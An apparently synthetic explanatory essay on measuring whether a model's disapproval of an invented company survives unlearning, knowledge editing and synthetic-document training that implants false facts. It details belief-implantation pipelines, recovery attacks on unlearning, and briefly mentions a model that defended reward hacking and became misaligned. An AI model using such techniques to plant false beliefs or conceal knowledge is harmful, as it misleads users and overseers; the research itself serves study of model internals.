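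These scores need many trials. With 200 independent trials per score, the drop from −0.60 to −0.45 would have a standard error of about 0.08, so it could plausibly be chance, and the control's drop of 0.03 would be uninformative. Ten paraphrases of one question don't count as ten independent trials, because the model may treat them all alike. The formula is also unreliable for weak stances. If the model had started at −0.10, an error of 0.02 in the later score would change the remaining share by 40 percentage points.

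The choice of neutral point can matter even more. Suppose the invented company that scored −0.05 had no stated industry, and an invented chemical company scores −0.40. With −0.40 as the neutral point, the remaining share is (−0.45 + 0.40) / (−0.60 + 0.40) = 25%, not 73%. The model has kept most of its disapproval of Halden relative to a company with no stated industry, but only a quarter of its disapproval relative to another chemical company. A careful test would report both figures and average over several invented names, since a company's name alone can affect a model's judgement.

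### If the facts are only partly gone

Now suppose the model's recall of the three facts, measured with indirect questions, fell only from 90% to 50%. The model still has more than half of its original knowledge of them, so 73% is the share of the stance that survives partial removal. The remaining knowledge may be supporting the stance.

One way to estimate the effect of full removal is to assume that the stance weakens in proportion to recall. The model lost 40 of its 90 points of recall, or 44%, and with them 22% of its stance beyond the control. Losing all of its recall would then remove about 22 / 0.44 = 50% of the stance. The estimate also depends on the question format. On four-option questions, guessing gives 25%, so a fall from 90% to 50% would remove 40 of the 65 points above chance, or 62% of the knowledge.

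It is only a guess, though, that the disapproval weakens in proportion to the facts lost. Any one of the three facts might be reason enough to reject the bid, in which case the stance would persist until the last fact was removed and then disappear. Or the facts already lost might have been the only ones that mattered, and removing the rest would change little. As long as removing more facts doesn't strengthen the disapproval, at most 73% of it would survive, and possibly none.

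Researchers can remove the facts to several different degrees and plot the stance against recall. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026), a model's accuracy fell steadily as the share of material to be unlearned rose from 10% to 50%, so removing facts by degrees is possible. The plot would show whether the stance falls along with recall. If no version of the model lost the facts completely, any figure for full removal would still be an extrapolation.

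### What each outcome could mean

| Outcome | Simplest reading | Rival readings | Useful checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall disappears, the stance survives, and the control changes little | The model stores the stance separately from the facts | Some facts remain undetected; unlisted facts support the stance; the model falls back on its view of chemical companies | More indirect questions; removal of other reasons; the score of an unknown chemical company |
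| Recall falls partway and most of the stance survives | The remaining facts support the stance | The stance would have survived full removal too | Several degrees of removal |
| Recall disappears, the stance moves to neutral, and the control changes little | The stance depended on the facts | The model refuses or gives vague answers; it no longer recognises Halden at all | A separate count of refusals; questions about Halden's products |
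| Recall disappears, and the stance weakens as much as in the control | The intervention did general damage | The control facts also supported the stance | Different control facts; stances on unrelated subjects |
| Recall survives but the stance changes | The intervention shifted the stance directly | The model can recite the facts but no longer uses them | Tasks that require the facts without asking for them |
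| The model now favours Halden | A replacement fact gave it a reason to | The intervention also taught praise of Halden | The same test with removal instead of replacement |

More than one explanation for a surviving stance can be true at once. A model might keep a trace of the spill, remember the injured worker and distrust chemical companies. Separate storage is the hardest explanation to establish, because researchers must mostly rule out the others and can't be sure they have listed every reason. They could remove facts in rounds, each time asking the model why a town might oppose a Halden plant and then removing whatever facts it cites. If the stance remained once the model had no particular reasons left, separate storage would look more likely. But each round risks further general damage to the model, so the control would need the same number of rounds.

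A stance can seem to disappear because the model has stopped giving usable answers, and this is the main explanation to rule out. Pope and colleagues found that a model trained to forget Harry Potter more often left blanks or wrote something vague when completing sentences about other people and things. A model that did this when asked about Halden would score close to neutral even if the facts had never mattered to its stance.

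### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists face a similar problem when a brain injury damages one ability and spares another. After surgery on his temporal lobes, a patient known as HM could not commit new events to long-term memory, but he could still repeat six digits. This is a single dissociation, and it doesn't prove that the two abilities depend on separate systems. Tim Shallice's 1988 book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* gives the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. That difference isn't evidence that the brain has a separate system for each, because rare words are harder to read.

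The same objection applies to Halden. Choosing the other bid may take less information than naming the river, so a model with damaged information about the company might still choose the other bid but be unable to name the river.

A double dissociation adds a case with the opposite pattern. A patient known as KF, whose left parietal lobe was injured, learned new material normally but could recall only the first of two digits. A difference in difficulty between the two tasks can't explain both patients' results. According to *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010), the leading theory at the time was that information reached long-term memory through short-term memory. Shallice replied that such a case was theoretically impossible when a colleague first told him about KF.

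To get the opposite pattern for Halden, researchers could take a fresh copy of the model and train it to treat Halden like any other company while keeping its knowledge of the spill. Suppose the copy that lost the facts has 10% recall and 73% of its stance, and the copy trained out of its stance has 85% recall and 15% of its stance. These results would rule out the possibility that both measures depend on a single store of information about Halden, with neither improving as the store shrinks. The lower recall of the copy without the facts would mean that it has the smaller store, but its stronger stance would mean that it has the larger one. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* uses the same argument about measures of conscious perception.

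This argument compares the two copies on each measure, so it isn't enough for one copy to keep more of its stance than its recall while the other does the reverse. Davies credits Shallice with identifying this trap. Suppose one copy has 60% recall and 90% of its stance, while another has 20% recall and 10% of its stance. The second copy is worse on both measures. A single store could produce this result if recall fell steadily as the store shrank, while the stance held up for a while before collapsing.

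Even a properly crossed result does not prove that there are two separate systems. Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, answered Dunn and Kirsner's *What can we infer from double dissociations?* (2003) with an example from digestion. One person is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another the reverse, yet both foods pass through the same digestive system and differ only in a few chemical steps. Similarly, recall and disapproval of Halden could use almost all the same weights and differ only in a few that help to name the river or to choose a bid. *Systemic neuropsychology* (2026) cites earlier work in which double dissociations arose in artificial neural networks without separable components. Language models are also artificial neural networks, so the warning applies directly to them.

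The argument against a single store also assumes that each measure moves in only one direction as the store shrinks. This assumption could fail if the model knows facts in Halden's favour, such as that the company paid for the clean-up, because losing them could increase its disapproval. Kadlec and van Rooij (2003), in *Beyond Existence*, examined a related pattern from Dunn and Kirsner's earlier work, in which two measures rise together under some conditions and move in opposite directions under others. They constructed a case in which two processes produce this pattern even though one completely determines the other. So evidence for two processes doesn't show that they are independent.

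Davies accepts that other explanations are always possible, but argues that the same is true of evidence throughout science. On his view, a double dissociation is evidence for separate systems if they explain it better than the alternatives do. Models allow a cleaner comparison than patients in one respect, because two copies of a model start out identical. Patients may have differed before their injuries, and Shallice (1991), in *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure*, lists such differences among the things that can mislead researchers.

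The comparison with brain injury is weaker in another respect. Davies notes that neuropsychologists assume an injury can remove parts of the system but not add new ones, whereas unlearning usually involves further training, which can add new behaviour. The copy with the facts removed might have learned to avoid the subject of Halden altogether, and in a choice between two bids, avoiding Halden looks the same as disapproving of it.

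## How do unlearning methods remove facts, and how much do they leave behind?

Most unlearning methods train the model a little further on two sets of text. The forget set contains material the model should lose, such as questions and answers about Halden's spill, cover-up and fine. The retain set contains material it should still know, such as facts about other companies. The methods differ mainly in what they teach the model to do with the forget set. Some mostly teach it to stop giving an answer, which may leave much of the fact in the weights.

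### Four training objectives

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. Let p be the probability that the model gives the correct answer when someone asks where Halden's waste went. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to raise p. Gradient ascent adjusts them to minimise

loss = log p

averaged over the forget set, as Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) define it in *Knowledge Beyond Language*. This loss has no lowest value. It is about −0.1 when p is 0.9 and −6.9 when p is 0.001, and it can go on falling, so training keeps pushing hard against an answer the model has almost stopped giving. Nothing in the formula determines what the model should write instead. Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, note that gradient ascent can also damage a model's fluency and general abilities.

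Many versions therefore add a term for the retain set. In gradient difference, one of three methods tested by Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, the formula is

loss = −(loss on the forget set) + α × (loss on the retain set)

Here the loss on each set is the ordinary training loss, −log p, and a larger α gives the retain set more protection.

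Negative preference optimisation, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024, makes the push weaken as the fact fades. It compares p with p₀, the probability the model gave the same answer before unlearning:

loss = (2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

This loss can't fall below zero. With the setting β at 1, the gradient with respect to log p starts at the same size as in gradient ascent. It drops to 18% of that size once p is a tenth of p₀, and to 2% once p is a hundredth of p₀. Smaller values of β make the method behave more like gradient ascent.

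Researchers can combine either method with a penalty for drift on the retain set:

penalty = λ × Σ P(w) log(P(w)/P₀(w))

P₀(w) and P(w) are the probabilities of each possible next word w before and after unlearning, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the model's predictions on the retain set are unchanged. The answer about the spill should then become unlikely while the model can still give the address of Halden's head office, provided that the retain set includes facts of that kind.

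Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, changes the activations inside the model instead of targeting its answers. When the model reads text from the forget set, training pushes the activations h at a chosen layer towards a fixed random direction u. When it reads text from the retain set, training holds them near their old values h₀:

loss = ‖h(forget text) − c·u‖² + α × ‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²

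The double bars denote distance, and c sets the length of the random vector. When the model processes text about Halden's spill, its later layers receive something close to noise, so it can't name the river. But the weights that link Halden to the river may be almost intact, and a question worded differently from the forget set might not trigger the scrambling.

The fourth approach trains the model to say that it doesn't know. In *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues, 2026), the main part of the objective is

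loss = −log p("Unknown")

for each question about the subject. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so raising this one lowers the probability of the river. The model could learn this new reply without losing anything it knows about the spill.

Sun and colleagues avoid choosing a reply for the model. They wrote 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions about each person the model should forget, and trained it to give every option the same probability, by minimising the KL divergence between its answers and a flat distribution. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then refused about 93% of open-ended questions about these people, although the training had used only multiple choice. (The researchers adjusted the learning rate until the model refused, so this was not entirely a by-product.)

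They also propose that unlearning succeeds when a model is as uncertain about a fact as a model that never trained on it. They contrast this with obfuscation, which adds false alternatives but leaves the original link in place. For example, a model might learn to answer that Halden's waste went to a landfill, but still answer "yes" when asked whether Halden polluted the river.

### Removing everything about one subject

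Instead of removing chosen facts, entity-level unlearning removes everything a model knows about a subject. Han and colleagues write K(e) for the set of facts about an entity e, so the forget set for several entities is

K_f = K(e₁) ∪ K(e₂) ∪ … ∪ K(e_m)

The unlearned model should no longer recall, generate or depend on anything in this set, and should otherwise perform as before. The word "depend" makes this definition demanding. A model would fail to meet it by turning down Halden's bid because of the spill, even if it could say nothing about the spill.

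Removing the facts one at a time tends to fail, according to Han and colleagues, because each removal calculates its own change to the weights and these changes can conflict. Some wordings then still bring out the original fact. Their method collects facts about the subject from the public database Wikidata, turns them into prompts, paraphrases them and keeps the most informative ones. For each prompt j it finds a small shift δ_j to the activations h_j that makes "Unknown" the likely answer, with a penalty that keeps the shifted activations close together:

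penalty = λ × ‖(h_j + δ_j) − average of (h_k + δ_k) over the earlier prompts‖²

The method then changes the weights so that they produce these shifts by themselves.

Entity-level unlearning would remove the facts about Halden's injured worker and unpaid supplier, which the researchers forgot to list, if the collection of facts included them. A database like Wikidata might well leave out both. More seriously, the method also removes what the model needs to recognise the company. If the model then treats Halden like any unknown firm, its disapproval may have depended on the three facts, or it may no longer know which company the name refers to. A forget set that covers everything written about Halden would also include posts calling it a disgrace, so the unlearning would target the stance directly. A stance test therefore needs narrower unlearning, with Halden's products and location in the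 retain set. Entity-level unlearning is more useful as a comparison, since it shows how the model treats the name "Halden" when it knows almost nothing about the company.

### Retraining on some facts to recover others

Deeb and Roger wanted to know whether unlearning removes facts from the weights or only makes them harder to bring out. Their definition of removal uses a counterfactual. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had instead dated from 1949, and a model had learned that and then unlearned it, the resulting weights should look no different, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols, the mutual information between the unlearned weights U(θ) and the correct answer Y should be zero:

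I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so they approximated it with a retraining test. They took a set of facts chosen so that knowing some would not help anyone guess the rest, and unlearned all of them. Then they retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. If unlearning had only taught the model to withhold this kind of fact, retraining might undo the habit and bring back facts that the retraining never mentioned. If the facts were gone, the model should still have to guess. They calculated

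recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

on the facts held out of the retraining.

Researchers tried gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and limited the loss of accuracy on the retain set to 5%. For facts the model had learned in its original training, such as the years of twentieth-century events, the recovery rate after retraining was above 88% for every method. Even when they applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining brought back many of the years.

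The recovery rate somewhat overstates recovery because it doesn't subtract the 25% that guessing would score on these four-option questions. Suppose the original model scored 60% and the unlearned one scored 53% after retraining. The recovery rate would be 88%, but the unlearned model would have recovered only 28 of the 35 points above chance, or 80%, which is still most of the knowledge.

On one of the four datasets, unlike the others, two of the unlearning methods seem to have removed most of the information. This dataset consisted of invented people with random birth years, which the researchers had first trained into the model. In an early version of the paper, retraining recovered these facts too. A reviewer's question led Deeb and Roger to discover that some names appeared more than once with different birth years. After they replaced the duplicates, the recovery rate fell below 35%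 for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, compared with at least 25% for guessing alone. The rate for RMU remained high.

Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added in a late, brief round of training are stored more superficially in the weights and are easier to remove, though they tested only one such dataset. If they are right, cleanly removing facts about an invented company would not show that the same method works on facts about a company covered in the model's original training data.

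The researchers also checked whether the test could detect hidden birth years, because the earlier failure to recover them would mean little if it couldn't. They trained birth years into the first half of the model's layers and then unlearned them by changing only the second half, so the first half still contained them. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%, which shows that the test can detect facts known to remain in the weights. It could still miss some if each fact were hidden in a different part of the weights, because recovering one would not recover the others.

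### Related facts, other languages and faint traces

A model can lose a fact but keep enough related knowledge to work it out again. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* with 200 facts from each of two models. After making a model unlearn a fact, they asked it about connected facts up to three links away and kept those it affirmed with enough confidence. A stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, then rated from 0 to 5 how easily someone could infer the target fact from these facts alone. In one case, the model became unsure whether B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto, but it still linked the firm to Brookfield Office Properties and that company to the building.

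They measured the effectiveness of unlearning as

effectiveness = (score before − score after) / (score before)

When the score took related facts into account instead of covering only the target fact, unlearning effectiveness was at least 20% lower in most settings and over 30% lower in more than half. Facts that the model held with low confidence also helped the judge infer the target.

Some of these drops are less serious than they sound, because the unlearning had barely worked. In one setting, effectiveness fell by 74%, but only from 0.027 to 0.007. In one of the most successful settings, it fell only from 0.963 to 0.941, but about 39% of the model's answers about irrelevant neighbouring facts had also changed. The judge also made the inferences, which the unlearned model might never make itself.

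In the Halden example, the related facts might be that dead fish washed up below the plant in June and that the town closed its bathing beach the same week. Even if the model never infers a spill from these facts, they are mild reasons to oppose a new plant, so they belong on the list of supporting facts.

Facts can also survive in another language. Hwang and colleagues invented 200 people and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on facts about them in eight languages. They then applied unlearning to some of the facts in all eight, and tested the model in these languages and in Spanish and Afrikaans. For each pair of languages, they took the facts the model failed to give in the first and calculated what percentage it gave in the second. After negative preference optimisation, the average was 15 to 37% when the second language was one used in training, depending on the size of the forget set, and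 10 to 15% when it was Spanish or Afrikaans.

This measure could inflate the figures because it counts a fact as forgotten in Tamil even if the model could never state it in Tamil. When the first language was English, the model gave a smaller share of the missing facts in another training language, 7 to 17%. A Halden test run only in English could therefore still miss knowledge that the model can express in German.

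Fainter traces may remain when no question works in any language. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, measured how much of the original training's effect remained on the log-probability of a sentence stating the fact:

remaining share = (log p now − log p before learning) / (log p just after learning − log p before learning)

The earlier figure of about 69% is the median of this share over 54 cases. The facts in these cases faded during later training, not through unlearning, so it doesn't show how any unlearning method performs. O'Neill and colleagues measured only one sentence per fact and did not show that anyone could recover the facts.

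### Which facts leak?

Facts that are closely linked to the rest of the forget set might be the hardest to remove, since so many other facts lead back to them. Whether this is true seems to depend on the method. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, mapped which names occur together in the Harry Potter books and in Wikipedia articles about US senators. They scored each question by the names it mentioned:

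score = Σ (times the question mentions the name) × 0.85^(steps to the nearest central name)

Before unlearning, four models were more likely to answer high-scoring questions, those about well-connected facts, with average correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. One unlearning method, which trained the models to continue prompts about the subject with generic text, weakened the correlation to between 0.16 and 0.33, so well-connected facts were still the most likely to remain. Gradient ascent with a KL penalty reversed the correlation to between −0.14 and −0.25, so well-connected facts became the most likely to disappear. Shah and colleagues suggest that connected facts share weights, so gradient ascent on one fact also damages the others, and the damage accumulates in the facts with the most connections.

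The spill, the cover-up and the fine are closely linked. If the suggestion is right, gradient ascent might damage all three and anything else that uses the same weights, possibly including the model's disapproval, while training on generic text might leave all of it in place. Two teams could then report opposite results for the same stance because they used different methods.

The evidence for the reversal has weaknesses. A correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in recall. To test for causation, Shah and colleagues reworded questions to mention more, or fewer, connected names. Mentioning more raised recall from 11% to 69% after training on generic text and lowered it from 13% to 4% after gradient ascent. But the score describes the question rather than the fact, and an extra name can also work as a hint. Persuasive wording can also bring out facts that a plain question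 doesn't. After gradient ascent, the persuasive style with the highest average score raised recall for every model on both subjects, which is hard to reconcile with a negative correlation.

### When a recovery test supplies the answer

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) question this evidence of leftover knowledge, arguing that a recovery test can add information to the model that researchers then mistake for information it already had.

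Phi-1.5 was released before a popular dataset of invented authors was published, so it could not have learned about them. After researchers trained it on some multiple-choice questions about these authors, its accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly. Facts about different invented people should be independent, so the questions evidently shared patterns that helped the model guess. If an unlearned model had improved in the same way, researchers might have concluded that it had kept the facts.

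Prompts can add information too. One kind of recovery test uses a computer search to find a string of up to 100 symbols that makes a model produce answers it was meant to forget. Feng and colleagues calculate that such a string can carry about 1,500 bits, and that about 1,430 bits would be enough to encode the correct answers in one published result. The string therefore could have held the answers, but the search had used fewer than ten of the roughly 1,300 questions and had no direct access to the rest. In a more convincing experiment, the researchers trained a model on all the answers, found a string that worked on it, and gave that string to a copy without this training. The copy's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

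The question format can make recovery look better than it is. With one such string, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when researchers took the answer letter to which it assigned the highest probability, but only 26.3% when it had to write the answer.

Deeb and Roger had partly anticipated the first objection. When they retrained a model that had never learned the invented birth years, it scored at most 31.2% on the held-out ones, so the retraining taught it little. They could not run the same control on historical dates, because they had no comparable model without them. They also scored multiple-choice answers, so the 88% may overstate what their models could have written unprompted. Yet retraining seems unlikely to supply everything that comes back. Feng and colleagues themselves cite an earlier study in which a model's accuracy on biology questions fell from 64.4% to 29.9% after unlearning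 with RMU, then rose to 62.4% after training on five examples from the retain set. Five examples can't contain the answers to hundreds of other questions.

A gap between formats also matters less for testing a stance than for stopping a model from writing dangerous instructions. A model that can pick the right river from four options may still retain some information about the spill, even if it can't write a sentence about it, and it may not need much more than that to choose between two bids.

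### Checks before a stance counts as surviving

A model that says "I don't know" about the river has passed only the easiest check. Before researchers conclude that its disapproval has outlived the three facts, they should also establish the following:

- **Recall:** The model does no better than a reference model on indirect questions, whether in multiple choice, in written answers or in other languages it knows well.
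- **Inference:** The model no longer affirms related facts that point to the spill, such as the closed beach.
- **Likelihood:** The model finds "Halden spilled waste into the river" no more probable than the reference model does.
- **Retraining:** Training on similar facts brings back no more about Halden than it does in the reference model.
- **Recognition:** The model still knows what Halden makes and where it operates.

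The retraining check needs more than one company because the facts about Halden aren't independent. Telling a model about the fine suggests that Halden did something wrong. Researchers could unlearn comparable facts about 100 companies, retrain the model on the facts about 80 of them, and test it on the other 20, including Halden. They should retrain a separate copy, because training on dozens of corporate scandals could change the model's view of every company. Facts from the original training will often have no reference model, so questions about invented companies would have to serve as a rougher baseline.

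If the model fails one of these checks, the stance has survived only the loss of the ability to state the facts, which is a weaker result than surviving their removal. None of the four objectives has a term for how the model handles Halden's bid. They change its answers or activations on text like that in the forget set. A request to compare two bids may look quite different from that text, so the old link between Halden and wrongdoing could still affect the model's choice.

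A slight bias against Halden is enough to decide between equal bids, so even faint traces like those O'Neill and colleagues measured might preserve the choice. However, none of the researchers in this section measured a stance.

However, a fact that retraining can recover may have no effect on the model's behavior before retraining. In the experiments on invented birth years, gradient difference removed most of the information, while RMU mostly hid it. Researchers could test whether hidden facts affect a stance by using the two methods to make two copies of a model that both fail every question about Halden, only one of which regains the facts after retraining. If only that copy still disapproves of Halden, the hidden facts are probably sustaining its disapproval. If both disapprove equally, the hidden facts probably matter little. Each copy would need its own matched control, since the two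 methods may do different kinds of damage.

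## Can a fact be replaced with a false one that the model believes?

Unlearning should remove a model's information about who polluted the river. Knowledge editing replaces it with a different answer, for example that Ostrey, another invented company, caused the spill. The new fact is also a mild reason to side with Halden, which was blamed for Ostrey's spill. So if the model's disapproval of Halden depended on the spill, its stance should become neutral after the edit, or even favorable.

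After the replacement, the model should also start to turn down Ostrey's bids. If it does but still turns down Halden's, the new fact is strong enough to affect its choices, and something else probably sustains its disapproval of Halden. If neither score moves, the model may never have accepted the new fact. This check is imperfect because it may be easier to create a stance on an unknown company than to undo one on a familiar company.

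All of this assumes that the model believes the replacement. Researchers have three main ways to supply a false fact, which differ widely in how much of the model's behaviour they change.

### From a prompt to an edit of the weights

The easiest way is to state the new fact in the system prompt, the instructions a model reads before the user's first message. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 prompts for each false fact, making them as convincing as possible, and kept the one that worked best. However, a prompt leaves the old fact in the weights and mentions Halden and a spill just before the stance questions.

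Direct weight editing changes the stored fact itself. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where a model recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL the start of a sentence, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and added noise to the numbers that represented the subject's name. Over 1,000 facts, this lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. They then restored the original activations one at a time. Restoring just one, in a middle layer at the end of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. Most of that effect passed through the component that works rather like a lookup table.

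Their editing method, ROME, treats the weights W of one such component as a memory. A key k represents the subject, and multiplying it by the weights gives a value, Wk, which represents what the model recalls about the subject. An edit has three steps:

1. Find the key k\*. The researchers run the model on the subject's name after 50 short random texts, and average the activations at the end of the name.
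2. Find the value v\*. A search looks for an output that makes the model complete the sentence with the new answer, with a penalty for changing how it completes "[subject] is a".
3. Change the weights so that the key k\* produces the value v\*:

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Multiplying the new weights by k\* gives exactly v\*. C, estimated from Wikipedia, summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Dividing by C steers the change away from directions that other subjects use heavily.

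Edits of this kind work in one direction, and Meng and colleagues note that the reverse statement needs its own edit. Making the model complete "The company that polluted the river is" with "Ostrey" changes what it recalls about the polluter. But the stance questions mention only Halden, and the model might still recall the spill when it reads that name. Researchers would need further edits with Halden as the subject, such as one stating that its waste went to a licensed treatment plant.

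Many edits in a row tend to damage a model. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, reduced the damage by multiplying each change Δ by a matrix P before adding it to the weights. P removes any part of the change that would alter the output for a set of keys K₀, taken from 100,000 facts the model should keep:

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the method scored 98.9% on the edited statements and 94.2% on paraphrases of them. The model's score for leaving other facts unchanged fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, though rival methods did worse. These scores measure little more than whether the model can restate the new fact, so the high ones don't show that replacing a fact is nearly a solved problem.

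### Training on documents from an altered world

Synthetic document fine-tuning makes the model learn the false fact much as it learned true ones, by reading about it in many places. Slocum and colleagues used the following procedure:

1. Describe a world in which the claim is true, in several paragraphs that include background, supporting evidence and consequences. For Halden, investigators might trace the waste to a pipe at Ostrey's plant, and the regulator might cancel the fine.
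2. Have a language model list types of document that could exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, then think of specific documents of each type, write them and revise them. The researchers generated 40,000 documents for each fact, at a cost of about $80.
3. Add 40,000 ordinary web pages, and put a short marker at the start of each synthetic document. The model sees the marker but does not learn to produce it. Without these precautions, the trained model tends to bring up the new fact in unrelated answers.
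4. Train the model to predict all this text.

The documents must agree with one another and state the claim clearly, but realism matters much less. When the researchers added a notice to every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false, the notice weakened belief only in the most absurd claims.

### How deep does the belief go?

Slocum and colleagues use "belief depth" to mean the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like genuine knowledge. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Five concerned events after the model's training data ended, so nothing in that data contradicted them. Another five changed earlier events. For example, Kansas voters rejected a 2022 proposal to remove abortion protections, but in the false version it passed. Five were subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete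 repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The other nine were egregious, such as the claims that gravity follows an inverse cube law or that bakers recommend 450°F for cakes instead of 350°F.

The first set of tests measured generality, meaning whether the model used the fact in tasks that didn't ask about it. A model given the false baking temperature had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers. Prompting and synthetic documents usually passed, except on egregious facts, while AlphaEdit did poorly throughout.

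The researchers attribute AlphaEdit's failure to the form of its edits, which each link a short subject to a short object, while a story has many parts. "The amendment passed by 52% to 48%" is too brief to connect with the rest of the Kansas story. But in a fuller sentence, the activations at the end of the subject also carry information about everything before it, so the edit attaches the new answer to that mixture. Adding more rewordings of each claim didn't help.

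When the researchers told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, belief in the implanted facts fell substantially in the prompted models but only slightly in those trained on synthetic documents. In the Kansas case, the prompted model and the AlphaEdit model said that voters had rejected the amendment, while the document-trained model still said it had passed. Document-trained models also mostly held their position through four turns of argument with another model. Longer reasoning had no consistent effect on a different model, Qwen3-32B, which changed sides partway through its reasoning at most 10% of the time.

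Egregiously false facts were the main exception. A model trained on documents claiming that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A Halden test could have the same problem if the model treated the false fact as true in conversations about the river but not when comparing bids.

The third set of tests used probes, simple classifiers that learn to tell true statements from false ones by the activations they produce in a model. Standard probes classed most facts implanted by prompting or by documents as true, and the original facts as false. The researchers then tried a harder test on a smaller model, training probes specifically to catch implanted falsehoods. These probes caught most of them, but missed all the facts about events after the training data ended and three of the five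 about earlier events. Catching an implanted fact doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, since the probes may respond to quirks of the synthetic documents, which use words of surprise more often than ordinary web text does.

Like the Kansas claim, the claim about Ostrey contradicts news reports but no basic knowledge of the world, so synthetic documents would have a good chance of implanting it. A world-famous disaster would probably be harder to reassign. Researchers can estimate the difficulty beforehand by giving the original model a choice between the true and false versions and measuring the probability it assigns to the false one. Across the 24 facts, that probability accounted for about 60% of the variation in most measures of belief.

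### Belief or pretence?

A model could pass many of these tests by playing a character who believes the false fact. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that synthetic documents don't rule this out, and that checking an implanted belief is about as hard as checking any other. A model playing someone who thinks Halden is innocent might also play someone who likes Halden, so its stance could change even if it had never depended on the spill.

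Two experiments by Slocum and colleagues count against pretence as a general explanation. In one, they trained a model on conversations that instructed it to pretend a false fact was true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer asserted the fact, so learning to pretend had different results from learning from documents. In the other, they set up situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm. A model told to pretend dropped the false fact much more often than a document-trained model did, at least for subtle errors and altered past events. However, the researchers tested only factual beliefs, and they list beliefs about values as an open question. The model that defended reward hacking in debate but still became misaligned shows that their tests also don't cover everything a belief might affect.

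Training on documents normally produces a new model for each set of facts. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger tried to avoid this repeated training by making a single model that would believe any fact placed between special tags in its prompt. This method gives more reason to ask whether the model is only pretending to believe the fact. Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in the tags. They then supplied facts not covered in training and measured the belief rate, which is how often the model acted on a fact without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000.

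The same language model wrote both the training facts and the test facts, which may have made the task easier. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate rose from about 0.16 after 100 training facts to about 0.6 after 4,000. After a user told it twice that it was wrong, the trained model held to the false fact in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model.

Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning the tags, which raised the 47% to 55%. But they point out that this trained the model on what they were measuring, so it may only have learned not to mention the tags. They also used the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a model's activations into words, to count words such as "false" and "mistaken". Just after reading a false fact in the tags, the original model averaged 0.53 such words among the top ten, compared with 0.01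 for a true fact. The trained model averaged about 0.01 for both. This is some evidence against pretence, but it comes from the 8-billion-parameter model. A 27-billion-parameter model acted on the facts about 90% of the time but did so without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time, so it was mostly following the tags.

The tags would let researchers measure the stance with identical weights each time, first with the Ostrey claim in the tags, then with an irrelevant fact, then with nothing. Differences between the scores could not come from different amounts of damage during training, as they could if researchers trained models on documents about a single fact. Such training can also disturb the comparison with invented companies. Sutradhar and Roger found that it raised the average probability a model gave to invented things being real from 0.8% to 34%, compared with 12% for the tag-trained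 model, so researchers should measure the neutral point again after training. However, like any prompt, the tags bring up the spill just before the stance question.

### What else has to change?

The claim that Ostrey caused the spill doesn't explain why Halden hid it or why the regulator fined Halden. The regulator may have made a mistake, which would be a reason to sympathize with Halden, or Halden may have been protecting a business partner, which would still be a reason to disapprove. Because the claim is consistent with both explanations, it doesn't determine what the model's stance should be after the edit.

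Philosophers have long studied this problem as belief revision, the question of how a rational person should adjust their other beliefs after learning something new. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that knowledge editing faces the same difficulties. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, we would have little reason to prefer any one of the many possible new addresses. The right adjustment also depends on what the model already believes. A model that considers regulators almost infallible could reasonably infer from the fine that Halden did something wrong, regardless of who caused the spill.

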